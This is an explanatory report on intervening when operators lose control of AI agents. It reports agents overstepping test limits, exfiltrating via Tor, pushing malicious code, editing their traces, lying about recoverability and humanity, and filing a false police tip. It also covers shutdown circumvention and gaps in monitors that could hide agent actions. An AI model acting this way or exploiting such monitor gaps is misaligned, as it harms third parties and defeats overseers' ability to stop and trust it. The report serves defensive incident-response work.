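# Procedures for intervening in AI agents whose operators have lost control

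## What it means for an operator to lose control of an agent

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. An agent that holds working passwords and payment rights can keep using them when its operator no longer directs it or has tried and failed to halt it. Procedures for intervening are the steps a responder then takes to stop the agent or limit what it does. The responder may be the operator, a company that rents out servers, a stranger whose systems the agent has entered, or a public authority.

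In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance on such incidents. Several leading AI companies had reported that summer that their models had escaped test environments, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. People call most of these events "loss of control", but the phrase covers situations that need quite different responses. Knowing what an agent consists of helps to tell them apart.

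### One invoice, step by step

An agent that pays a manufacturer's supplier invoices might receive one for €4,200 by email. The model at the centre of the agent is a file of numbers, called weights. A computer can use the weights only to turn an input, usually text, into an output, so the model cannot open the inbox itself. This computation is called inference, and it often runs on the servers of the company that developed the model. The harness, which is the software around the model, does everything else. It fetches the email, adds the manufacturer's standing instructions (pay invoices that match a purchase order, refer anything above €10,000 to a person) and sends both to the model.

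The model outputs a request to look up the purchase order. The harness carries out the request through a tool, a program it can call on the model's behalf, and feeds the result back to the model as more text. The next round of inference produces a request to compare the bank details with those on file, and the round after that produces a request to pay. The agent is this loop, which needs inference to produce each request and the harness to carry it out.

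The accounting system and the bank grant access to whoever presents the right credentials (keys, tokens and accounts), without recognising the agent as such. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that responds to customers' security incidents, advises companies to prepare for incidents by cataloguing these credentials, including API keys (passwords that one program presents to another), service accounts and the tokens that one system uses to delegate authority to another. A key works until it expires or someone cancels it, even if the program that first held it has stopped running.

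The agent's memory and sub-agents also matter when stopping it. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness keeps a memory, perhaps a file noting that a supplier changed banks in March. These notes survive a restart. For a large job, such as checking the addresses of 300 suppliers, the agent may start sub-agents, each with its own loop and sometimes running on another company's service. Once the main agent orders the €4,200 payment for Friday, the order sits in the bank's queue and needs no further action from the agent.

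In this task, the developer trained the model, the manufacturer is the operator, and a host supplies the machines that run the harness, the inference or both. The suppliers, the bank and anyone else affected by the agent's actions are third parties. A developer testing its own model is usually also the operator, and often the host, so it controls most of the means of stopping the agent. In the invoice case, those means are divided among several parties. The manufacturer can shut down the harness and cancel its own keys, but only the company running the inference can refuse to run the model, and only the bank can withdraw Friday's payment. Each party also has only part of the relevant information. The bank sees the payments but not the reasons for them, while the developer may see the reasons but not know which suppliers are real.

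### Five situations under one phrase

Suppose an agent pays an invoice for €14,000 without asking anyone for approval, a clerk tells it to halt, and it halts. The agent has acted outside its scope, and the money may be gone, but the operator can still intervene. In a review of 122 test runs, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found 19 cases, spread over 10 runs, of an agent going beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most of the 19 came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent in late July 2026. Because they were not independent failures, they are a poor basis for estimating a rate, but they do show how far one agent can go in a few days.

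The situation is worse if the agent continues after the clerk's message. A stop signal is a request for the agent to halt, and it works only if the agent complies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists circumventing shutdown mechanisms among the behaviours for which it finds growing evidence. If the agent doesn't comply, the operator needs an enforced stop, which halts the activity whether or not the agent cooperates, for example by switching off the machines the harness runs on.

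An agent can also comply fully with a stop and still leave things running. The clerk's stop ends the main loop but doesn't reach the sub-agents on the other company's service, so they go on checking addresses, and on Friday the bank pays. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, raised this difficulty about compromised agents. They warned that isolating a single machine may not be enough when an agent has access to several tools and connected services.

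An agent that would obey a stop command can keep running for months if nobody is watching it. The manufacturer may have gone out of business while its cloud account stays open, or its staff may not know what the agent has done. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and the company did not detect it for 72 days, according to an executive of the security firm Mitiga writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*.

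In the remaining situation, an agent runs where its operator has no access. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run a model, and the same list from the Institute for Security and Technology includes systems copying their weights to external servers. The manufacturer's off switch cannot stop a copy running elsewhere. Only the people who control the machines, networks and accounts that the copy depends on can halt it.

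### Two definitions and what they miss

The central term in the October 2026 guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is "SI control incident". The lawyer Frances Green explains in the National Law Review that such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, for defining the task's scope or ensuring human oversight. An event that stops short of this but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it is a "near-miss". The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. The harm need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and the unauthorised operation of physical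 machinery.

President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order, reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies to correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and leaves earlier regulations and contracts unchanged. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, although the order also calls for a proposed statutory definition within 60 days. An SI control incident is therefore a control incident involving an AI agent of any capability. In older writing on AI, "super intelligence" means only a machine intellect far beyond that of humans.

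The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment written for governments, uses "loss of control" much more narrowly, for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The two definitions lead to different conclusions about whether the operator has lost control at almost every point in the invoice agent example.

| What happens | Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Loss of control (International AI Safety Report) |
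|---|---|---|
| The agent pays above its limit and halts when told | Yes, if the payment is significant | No |
| The agent keeps paying after a stop signal | Yes, unless an attacker directed it | Only if enforced stops also fail or cost a great deal |
| The stop misses a sub-agent and a queued payment | No, if both belong to instructed work | No, while the bank and the other host can act |
| The manufacturer has closed and the agent runs on | No, while it keeps to its old instructions | Only if nobody else can stop it |
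| A copy runs on machines out of the manufacturer's reach | Yes, if the agent made the copy uninstructed; no, if a thief did | The likeliest candidate |

The agencies' definition does not depend on whether anyone can still stop the agent, so an operator can apply it early in an episode by comparing the record of actions with the record of instructions. But it does not cover an agent that faithfully carries out the instructions of an operator who no longer exists. It also excludes hijacked agents, because "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. If a hidden line in a fraudulent invoice tells the agent to pay a different account, an attack called prompt injection, the agencies treat the resulting payment as instructed. They treat a model that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue in the same way.

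Distinguishing a hijacked agent from one that departed from its task unprompted helps in working out what went wrong and deciding whom to tell, since the two need different repairs. It helps much less in the first hour. The bank sees money going to an unfamiliar account either way, and a responder who waits to learn where the instruction came from lets more payments through.

The International AI Safety Report's threshold is hard to apply during an incident, because nobody knows that regaining control is impossible until several attempts have failed. Responders can use it to classify an event afterwards, but hardly to decide when to act. It also excludes every episode that responders end with tolerable losses, and other responders could learn the most from those episodes.

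Other definitions fall between the two. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an operator has lost control when it can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. The most practical definition comes from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a paper about AI systems that companies use internally. Its test is whether people can still reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI system makes, within the time needed to prevent serious harm.

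Under that test, control is a matter of degree and depends on timing. If the bank releases its payments at four o'clock and the manufacturer needs until five o'clock to cancel the agent's key, the manufacturer has lost control of today's payments but not tomorrow's. It may also be able to halt the agent but not reverse what the agent has done, or even find out what that was. A responder can assess each of these abilities separately, without judging what the agent is aiming at.

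### The five stages of the federal guidance

The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, appeared on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies built on NIST's recommendations for computer security incidents, so the sequence is familiar to security teams.

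Operators should expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, and prepare accordingly. They should give each agent only the access its task requires, discard each computing environment after one use, and allow outbound network traffic only to listed destinations through a monitored gateway. They should also restrict persistence, meaning anything an agent leaves behind that could let it resume, such as a scheduled job, a stored key or a copy of itself. According to The Vanguard USA, copying of weights and unmonitored inference deserve particular attention. Preparation also includes drills, and senior leadership must be satisfied with the level of risk before a training run or test begins.

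Detection means defining the boundary of each agent's permitted activity and monitoring for departures from it. In the response stage, the operator preserves evidence, shuts down the affected activity automatically, pauses similar agents and revokes the credentials they have accessed. Recovery means verifying containment before any agent restarts. Reporting includes notifying the parties whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. It also includes any reports the law requires, voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA, and publication where appropriate.

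The stages are more a way of sorting tasks than a timetable. Reporting continues throughout an incident, according to the National Law Review, and a company that a stranger's agent has broken into starts at detection, perhaps with no preparation for agents at all. The stages may also be hard to follow because, as participants in NIST's May workshop warned, agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. According to NIST's report on the workshop, summarised in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, response cycles designed for conventional software may break down or prove incomplete.

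The guidance is voluntary and expressly not legal advice. Green, a lawyer, nonetheless expects courts and insurers to measure AI companies against it and contracts to adopt the new definitions, though this forecast is untested so soon after publication. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, in particular agents that are not yet public and run with reduced safeguards. The practices "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents.

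The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that this audience leaves out the victims. By the article's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026 of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation, and about half reached an outside party. Those parties included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency. The executive writes that none of them was training or evaluating an agent when it was hit. The executive also puts the true number of cases above 80, but this is a personal tally with no published method, and the argument does not depend on it.

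The agencies provide for victims only by asking the developer to notify them, and that notice can come late. OpenAI told Australia of the breach 84 days after it happened, and many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim may learn of an intrusion just as the evidence is being deleted. Under the guidance, developers also revoke the credentials they control, but victims must find and cancel any access the agent obtained on their side. The agencies want the model, harness, host machine and network monitored, but they omit the identity systems that issue and check credentials, where a victim would have the best chance of seeing someone else's agent at work.

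Organisations that adopt agents for their own use have separate advice in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the security agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued in the spring of 2026. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists its recommendations, which range from designing agents securely to operating them securely. They are useful to the manufacturer with its invoice agent, but of very little use to a hospital or a bank that has never run an agent and finds one in its systems. NIST plans further guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents but, according to MeriTalk, has set no deadlines.

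## Deciding whether to intervene when the agent's internal state cannot be seen

A hospital that finds a stranger's agent in its records system may see only an account opening patient files at three in the morning. The staff don't know which model is behind the account, what instructions it received or what it will do next. The agent's operator knows more, and the model's developer knows more still, but neither can reliably look inside the model to find out what its goals are. All three have to decide from outward signs whether to step in, usually before they understand what is happening.

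### What responders can see

The clearest evidence is what the agent has done. Every request to use a tool goes through the harness, so an operator that keeps the harness's logs has a list of the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the payments it ordered. Network equipment can record where data went and how much was sent. The systems on the receiving end also keep records, such as a bank's list of payment orders, and these are the most trustworthy because the agent usually can't alter them. It may well be able to alter its own traces. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* on its July 2026 tests describes an agent that proposed a change to a public software project and, when someone challenged the change, edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

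Responders can also set up canaries in advance. A canary is a decoy, such as a password that no task requires, that raises an alarm when anyone uses it. Two of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA concern detection: monitoring for unexpected activity, and validating and securing the monitors. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies suggest canaries as one way to detect agents that have obtained access outside their intended bounds. Ordinary work gives an agent no reason to use a canary, so false alarms should be rare, but canaries cannot detect an agent that never uses one.

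According to ExecutiveGov, participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that the usual security monitoring of networks, machines and identities may not capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by agents. For example, a hijacked invoice agent could log in with a valid key from its usual machine and send money through the usual channel, but to the wrong payee. The participants therefore wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of what happens between the agent's actions as well as the actions themselves.

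Even a complete set of such records doesn't show the agent's aim or plan. Suppose the invoice agent stops paying after a clerk tells it to. It may have complied, or it may have run out of invoices, and the log looks the same in both cases. Good behaviour is the hardest to interpret. As long as someone is watching, an agent that keeps to its limits because of its training leaves the same records as one that keeps to them only when watched.

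### What the agent says about itself

The clerk can ask the agent what it is doing, but the answer is another output of the same model that ordered the payments, so someone has to check it. The Institute for Security and Technology recounts a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, then created more than 4,000 fake user records. When people questioned it, it replied that the earlier version could not be restored. This was false and delayed the recovery.

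The institute reads the episode as deception by an agent trying to prevent intervention. That may be right, but a model can also give a confident wrong answer without that purpose, and the published facts are not enough to tell which happened. Either way, the responders were wrong to ask the agent's opinion of the restoration when they could have just tried it.

Outsiders can't count on an agent to admit that it is one. In tests before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model hired a worker through the TaskRabbit website to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it was a person with a vision impairment.

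What an agent reports is still useful as a lead. If it says it opened an account with a company, that company can confirm or deny it. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article about military AI, rightly argues that operators need records from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register their effects, and that the supervised AI must be unable to change those records. Operators need the same kind of records to prove that a stop has worked.

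### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read this text as it appears and flag anything alarming. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this one of the most promising ways to detect undesirable behaviour. It cites OpenAI's statement that the company uses such monitors during the training and evaluation of Astra, which was then unreleased. It also cautions that nobody yet knows how far to rely on them to catch everything that matters.

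Companies have begun to measure how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning. OpenAI has published results for several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and has released data and code so that others can run many of the same tests. Some of the tests use private or restricted data, so outsiders can't reproduce the full set. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six of the firm's evaluators would spend four months inside OpenAI. One of their four questions, still open when they began, is whether reasoning relevant to an attempt to subvert control would be detectable at all.

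A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each output, might reveal what its written reasoning omits, but they are hard to interpret. The Institute for Security and Technology explains that models pack several overlapping concepts into the same artificial neurons, so a concept exists only as a pattern across the network and nobody can find it by examining neurons one at a time. The institute also reports growing evidence of models concealing their reasoning from such inspection.

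Only the party running the model can inspect its activations, and often only that party sees its written reasoning, so the hospital has access to neither. If a developer finds reasoning that sets out a plan to avoid a shutdown, that is a strong reason to act, because innocent runs should seldom contain one. Harmless-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe, since the model may not have written down what mattered. According to Eurasia Review, the AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts for a report in May and concluded that the foundations of today's oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes effectively.

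### A test that leaves intent out

When operators can't see an agent's intent, they can use a test that doesn't depend on it. The Eurasia Review article proposes testing whether accountable people can prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope within the time that the mission requires. If they can't, control has failed for that operation, whether or not the system intended to defy anyone. This is close to the test in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, and both have the advantage that people can check them by timing the intervention.

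Suppose the bank releases the day's payments at four o'clock and an alert about the invoice agent arrives at ten past three. The clerk needs 20 minutes to find someone with authority to act. Cancelling the agent's key takes 25 minutes, and confirming with the bank that the payments are off takes another 10. These steps end at five past four, so the manufacturer has lost control of that day's payments. It would have kept control if the clerk had been free to act alone. Neither result depends on why the agent was paying the wrong people.

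The article separates three findings that call for different responses. The finding is a boundary violation if evidence shows that the system exceeded its authority, a failure of control if evidence shows that people couldn't contain the activity in time, and unverified control if the evidence is missing or unreliable. The author thinks organisations handle unverified control worst, because they carry on when they can't prove that anything dangerous is happening.

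Because the test leaves out intent, responders can't use it to distinguish a confused agent from one that is working around its restrictions. The difference matters when choosing between measures, since a partial measure may halt a confused agent but lead the other to find another route. The test also doesn't settle whether people should interrupt the agent, only whether they can. That decision depends on the harm that could follow from interrupting or not interrupting, and how likely that harm is.

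### Misbehaving or hijacked?

The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes hijacked agents, as The National Law Review notes, but a responder can seldom tell a hijacked agent from a misbehaving one during the event. An investigator would have to search everything the agent has read for a planted instruction and then show that the instruction caused the action. Running the agent again may not reproduce the incident because, as the workshop participants noted, AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions.

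Some cases are hard to classify even afterwards. In the AI Security Institute's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Like a hijacked agent, these later agents were acting on text from outside, but the text came from another agent in the same series of tests.

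During the event, the cause matters mostly for deciding which other agents to check. If a planted instruction caused the trouble, any agent that has read the same document is at risk, whatever model it runs on. If the model departed from its task unprompted, the responder should check other agents running that model on similar work. A responder who can't tell which happened should check both groups.

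### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI had to make such a decision on 28 July 2026. It was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents try to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and had completed 122 runs across seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. That morning, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

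The team running the tests began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and they declared a security incident. They stopped all related evaluations, including those that had raised no alarm, and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. The full review, which combined automated scanning of the transcripts with expert reading, took hours and days more and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

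Nobody at the institute knew what the agent believed when they stopped it. The published report still gives mixed evidence on whether the agent thought the outside world was part of a fictional exercise. To justify stopping it, the staff needed only to see that its actions were real and far out of scope, because stopping it lost them only some research time and interrupted no service that anyone depended on.

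The institute responded within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. For up to three days, the institute could have interrupted the agent but didn't know it needed to. It detected the traffic afterwards through general network monitoring, and concedes that monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The most serious attempt failed because a volunteer maintainer of the open-source project refused to approve the malicious code.

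### From an alert to a decision

Tor traffic from a test machine is an unusually clear sign. Most alerts are more doubtful, and simple arithmetic helps in deciding what response they justify. In an illustrative example, a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, and in one of every 1,000 an agent seriously exceeds its limits. A monitor catches 90% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other runs.

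The monitor triggers an alert for 90 of the 100 real cases and 999 of the 99,900 innocent runs. The company receives 1,089 alerts, of which only 90, about 8%, are real. The monitor is good, but innocent runs are so much more common that even the small share it flags far outnumbers the real cases.

An 8% chance may still be enough to act on. Stopping makes sense when

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the case is real, *e* is the chance that the stop works, *H* is the harm that a working stop would avert and *C* is the cost of stopping. Dividing both sides by *e* × *H* gives the threshold: stop when *p* is greater than *C* / (*e* × *H*). Suppose the harm is $2 million and the stop works 80% of the time. If stopping means a missed deadline that costs $20,000, the threshold is 20,000 / 1,600,000, or 1.25%, and the company should stop the agent on the strength of a single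 alert. If stopping takes down a service and costs $400,000, the threshold is 25% and one alert is not enough. At 8%, any stop that costs less than about $132,000 is worth making.

The company needs more evidence for the expensive stop. Suppose it checks each alert for a second sign, such as an unexplained outside connection, found in half of real cases and one in 20 false alarms. Among the 1,089 alerts, 45 real ones and about 50 false ones have the sign, so the probability that such an alert is real rises to about 47%, well above the threshold. This works only if the two signs are independent, and two monitors reading the same transcript may well make the same mistake.

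Checking also takes time. If half of the harm happens while the company looks for the second sign, stopping the agent can avert only $1 million and the threshold doubles to 50%. By then the evidence meets the original 25% threshold but not the new one. The company can avoid much of this loss by taking a cheap, reversible measure at the first alert, such as suspending the agent's payment rights, and checking afterwards.

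A false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had a monitor score the transcripts of agents doing software tasks, some of which also had a side task that the monitor wasn't told about. METR set the alert level so that the monitor flagged 5% of the innocent runs. At that rate, with the other figures unchanged, the company would receive 4,995 false alarms alongside its 90 real ones. An alert would then have less than a 2% chance of being real, which is barely enough to justify the $20,000 stop.

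### Numbers nobody has

The calculation depends heavily on how common real cases are, and no company can look that up. Even with the same monitor and the same two stops, different plausible guesses can lead to any of the possible decisions.

| Real cases among all runs | Chance that an alert is real | Make the $20,000 stop? | Make the $400,000 stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | No | No |
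| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | Yes | No |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | Yes | Yes |

The AI Security Institute's results don't fill the gap. The behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%, but the rate varied widely between models within this single exercise. It occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%), and none of the 44 with the other five models. The institute says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

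The monitor's catch rate is uncertain as well. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only AI companies that have published anything about monitoring their own agents. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial examples of attacks, but not how many of those examples pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged, but employees may catch only the obvious cases, so this doesn't show that the monitor catches subtle ones. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor and the share of test attacks that reach human review.

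Published catch rates may also be too high if agents behave differently when someone is watching. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, and that models can increasingly favour their grader's preferences over the user's instructions as a form of reward-based training continues. A catch rate measured on agents that aren't hiding anything is therefore poor evidence of how often deceptive agents would be caught.

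Concealment matters most when the monitor raises no alert. If the monitor really catches 90% of cases, a run without an alert has about a 1 in 9,900 chance of being a real case, roughly a tenth of the starting figure. If it catches only 30% of the agents that conceal what they are doing, the chance is about 1 in 1,400, so the absence of an alert tells the company very little.

### Warning levels and control scores

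Some frameworks offer graded warnings that don't require a base rate. The Institute for Security and Technology borrows its method from military intelligence, where analysts list the signs of an approaching attack in advance and watch for them. It calls the behaviours to watch for "indicators" and documented instances of them "indications". Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong objective in a new situation) and gradual drift in behaviour.

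Responders can use some of these far more easily than others. Unauthorised acquisition of resources has signs visible from outside, such as unusual permission requests, unexpected network connections and attempts to move data out. Scheming is by definition the covert pursuit of a goal. The signs the institute suggests for it, such as gaps in the written reasoning and invented justifications, can have innocent explanations and are mostly available only to whoever runs the model.

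The framework's warning levels run from 0, normal operation, to 5, where control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures don't work. They mostly describe the state of the field; level 2, for example, covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 4 covers widespread ones. A government could reasonably use the levels to decide how much to prepare, and a company might raise its estimate of the base rate as the level rises, but a bank couldn't use them to decide whether to block a particular account.

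*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a score for a single agent, which is closer to what the bank needs, though it was designed for military agents. The score combines six measures. The most useful one divides the change in behaviour that a correction produced by the change the operator intended. A ratio of 1 means the correction worked fully, and a ratio near 0 means the agent acknowledged it and carried on as before. The overall score is the lowest of the six measures, and below 0.6 the agent may take only reversible actions. Operators would also occasionally send probes, which are small corrections that the agent can't distinguish from routine commands. This partly addresses the problem of agents that behave well only when observed, although an agent that accepts a trivial correction might still resist a major one.

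Sahoo tests the idea only on an invented mission. A commander tells a group of surveillance drones to disregard a false target, and one of them acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. This response scores 0.67 on the correction measure, which alone would have led only to closer monitoring. The gap between the agent's beliefs and the operator's lowers the overall score to 0.58, and the drones are restricted as a result. The weakness of the example is that the operator can calculate this gap only if the agent reports its own confidence accurately, so the difficulty with agents' accounts of themselves remains.

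### How much of the activity anyone is watching

A monitor cannot detect problems in activity that it does not receive. In the summer of 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that the company uses to monitor its own agents. They had access to the internal code and the monitors' prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system covered, and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it.

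According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, researchers estimated that the monitor could examine only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on models that match or exceed GPT-5.5. If real cases were spread evenly over all the traffic, that share would be the most the monitor could catch, and a monitor that caught 90% of the cases in the traffic it examined would catch between 68% and 85% of them overall. The cases may not be spread evenly, especially if an agent can influence which route its work takes.

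The pair also found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. The public accounts don't describe any agent using these weaknesses. OpenAI says it has since patched all the ones that affected its working safeguards.

Outsiders have to take some of this on trust. METR and Redwood haven't verified the patches. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Their findings apply to the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the audit. Even so, the audit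 is better evidence than a company's own assurance, and it covers a developer with far more monitoring resources than most operators.

The federal guidance calls for operators to attack their own monitors, using both people and AI systems, to find weaknesses before an agent does. It also calls for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as misbehaviour by the agent, and some of these shutdowns can be automatic. The Eurasia Review article similarly recommends that, when evidence is missing, operators reduce the system's permissions in proportion to the uncertainty and move it to a safer mode that people have already tested.

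Under that rule, a missing log is not enough to call an agent uncontrollable, and the threshold calculation supports the rule. Suspending an agent's right to make payments for an hour may do very little harm, so even a small chance that the agent caused the outage can justify it. When the logs first stop arriving, a monitor that an agent has disabled looks much like one with a failed disk, and waiting for an engineer to find the cause leaves the agent unmonitored while the engineer investigates.

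## Finding the operator and settling who may order a stop

A hospital that finds an unknown account reading patient files can end the intrusion by closing the account, even if it doesn't know who runs or supplies the agent behind it. But the agent may still be running elsewhere with other accounts and perhaps other victims, and to stop it there, the hospital needs the people who run or supply it. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University.

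### Following the trail back

Like any other program that logs in, an agent leaves behind an account name, a key or token, and a network address. Each leads to a company that has a little more information about the operator.

Suppose the hospital's log shows that the account used a token issued by the vendor of the hospital's appointment software. The vendor can look up which customer holds the token and cancel it. The log also shows the network address the requests came from, and public registers show that this address belongs to a cloud host. The host knows who was renting the machine at that address at 3:02. If the machine runs only the harness, the model is running somewhere else, and the host's connection records may show where. The model's provider can then search its own records for requests that match the hospital's log and find the account that paid for them.

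Any of these steps can fail. A stolen token leads to the person it was stolen from, and a rented machine may belong to another victim. The agent in the AI Security Institute's tests sent data out through Tor, which hides the sender's address. If the operator runs downloaded weights on its own computers, there is no model provider to ask. Companies will seldom give a stranger a customer's name without a legal order, but they can forward a message to the customer or suspend the account, and the hospital should ask for both. It should also contact the vendor and the host at the same time, since either may reach the operator first.

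When an outside firm tests a model, there is another party to identify. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies while Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests the security of AI models, was evaluating it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) explains that one of the three had the same name as a fictional company in the test. A victim tracing that intrusion might well have reached Irregular before Google.

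Sometimes an agent leaves almost nothing that could lead to its operator. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, posing as a witness who could be contacted. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but hadn't told it not to submit forms. The website flagged the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

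### Identifiers and emergency contacts

Giving each agent its own identity would shorten the search. Two security executives quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend this for a company's own agents, and one wants the agent's identity kept separate from that of the person who launched it. An operator that receives a complaint can then see which agent held a key and cancel that key without locking out an employee.

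The hospital would benefit only if it could see the identity too. For example, each request an agent sends could carry a signed label with a contact point and a number for that run. The hospital could then call the contact, quote the number and skip most of the search. But if the harness adds the label, an agent that gets around the harness can send requests without it. It would be better to add the label at a gateway the agent can't alter, though that doesn't help once the agent has moved to another machine. Labels also tell every website the agent contacts who is running it. To limit this, the label could carry only a number that a registry can match to an operator in an emergency.

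Both sides need a contact point that someone answers at night. When OpenAI wrote to Services Australia about its agent's access to the Medicare statistics portal, it used a mailbox for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, and staff found it in a daily check at 2:12 p.m. the next day. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The intrusion was months old, so the more than five and a half days between the email and the shutdown probably mattered little, but they would have mattered a great deal if an agent had still been at work.

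The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar advises organisations to make themselves easy for AI developers to find and to put notification terms in their contracts with agent vendors. Those terms won't help when the agent comes from someone the hospital has no contract with, so it still needs a published contact.

### What to put in the first message

The hospital's first message should let whoever is on duty at the suspected operator find the agent within minutes. It needs:

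- the times of the activity, with the time zone, and the network addresses and account names involved
- enough of the token to identify it, but not the whole token, because anyone who read the message could then use it
- two or three of the agent's requests, copied exactly
- what the hospital has already blocked, and a phone number for someone who can speak for it

The hospital should then ask whether the agent belongs to the recipient and, if so, ask them to stop it, preserve all records and list everything the agent obtained or left behind. The message should separate what the hospital saw from what it suspects. The operator can check a statement that an account opened 340 files in 17 minutes, but may pass an accusation of theft to its lawyers. The hospital should also telephone, because the agent may handle the operator's email and read the message first.

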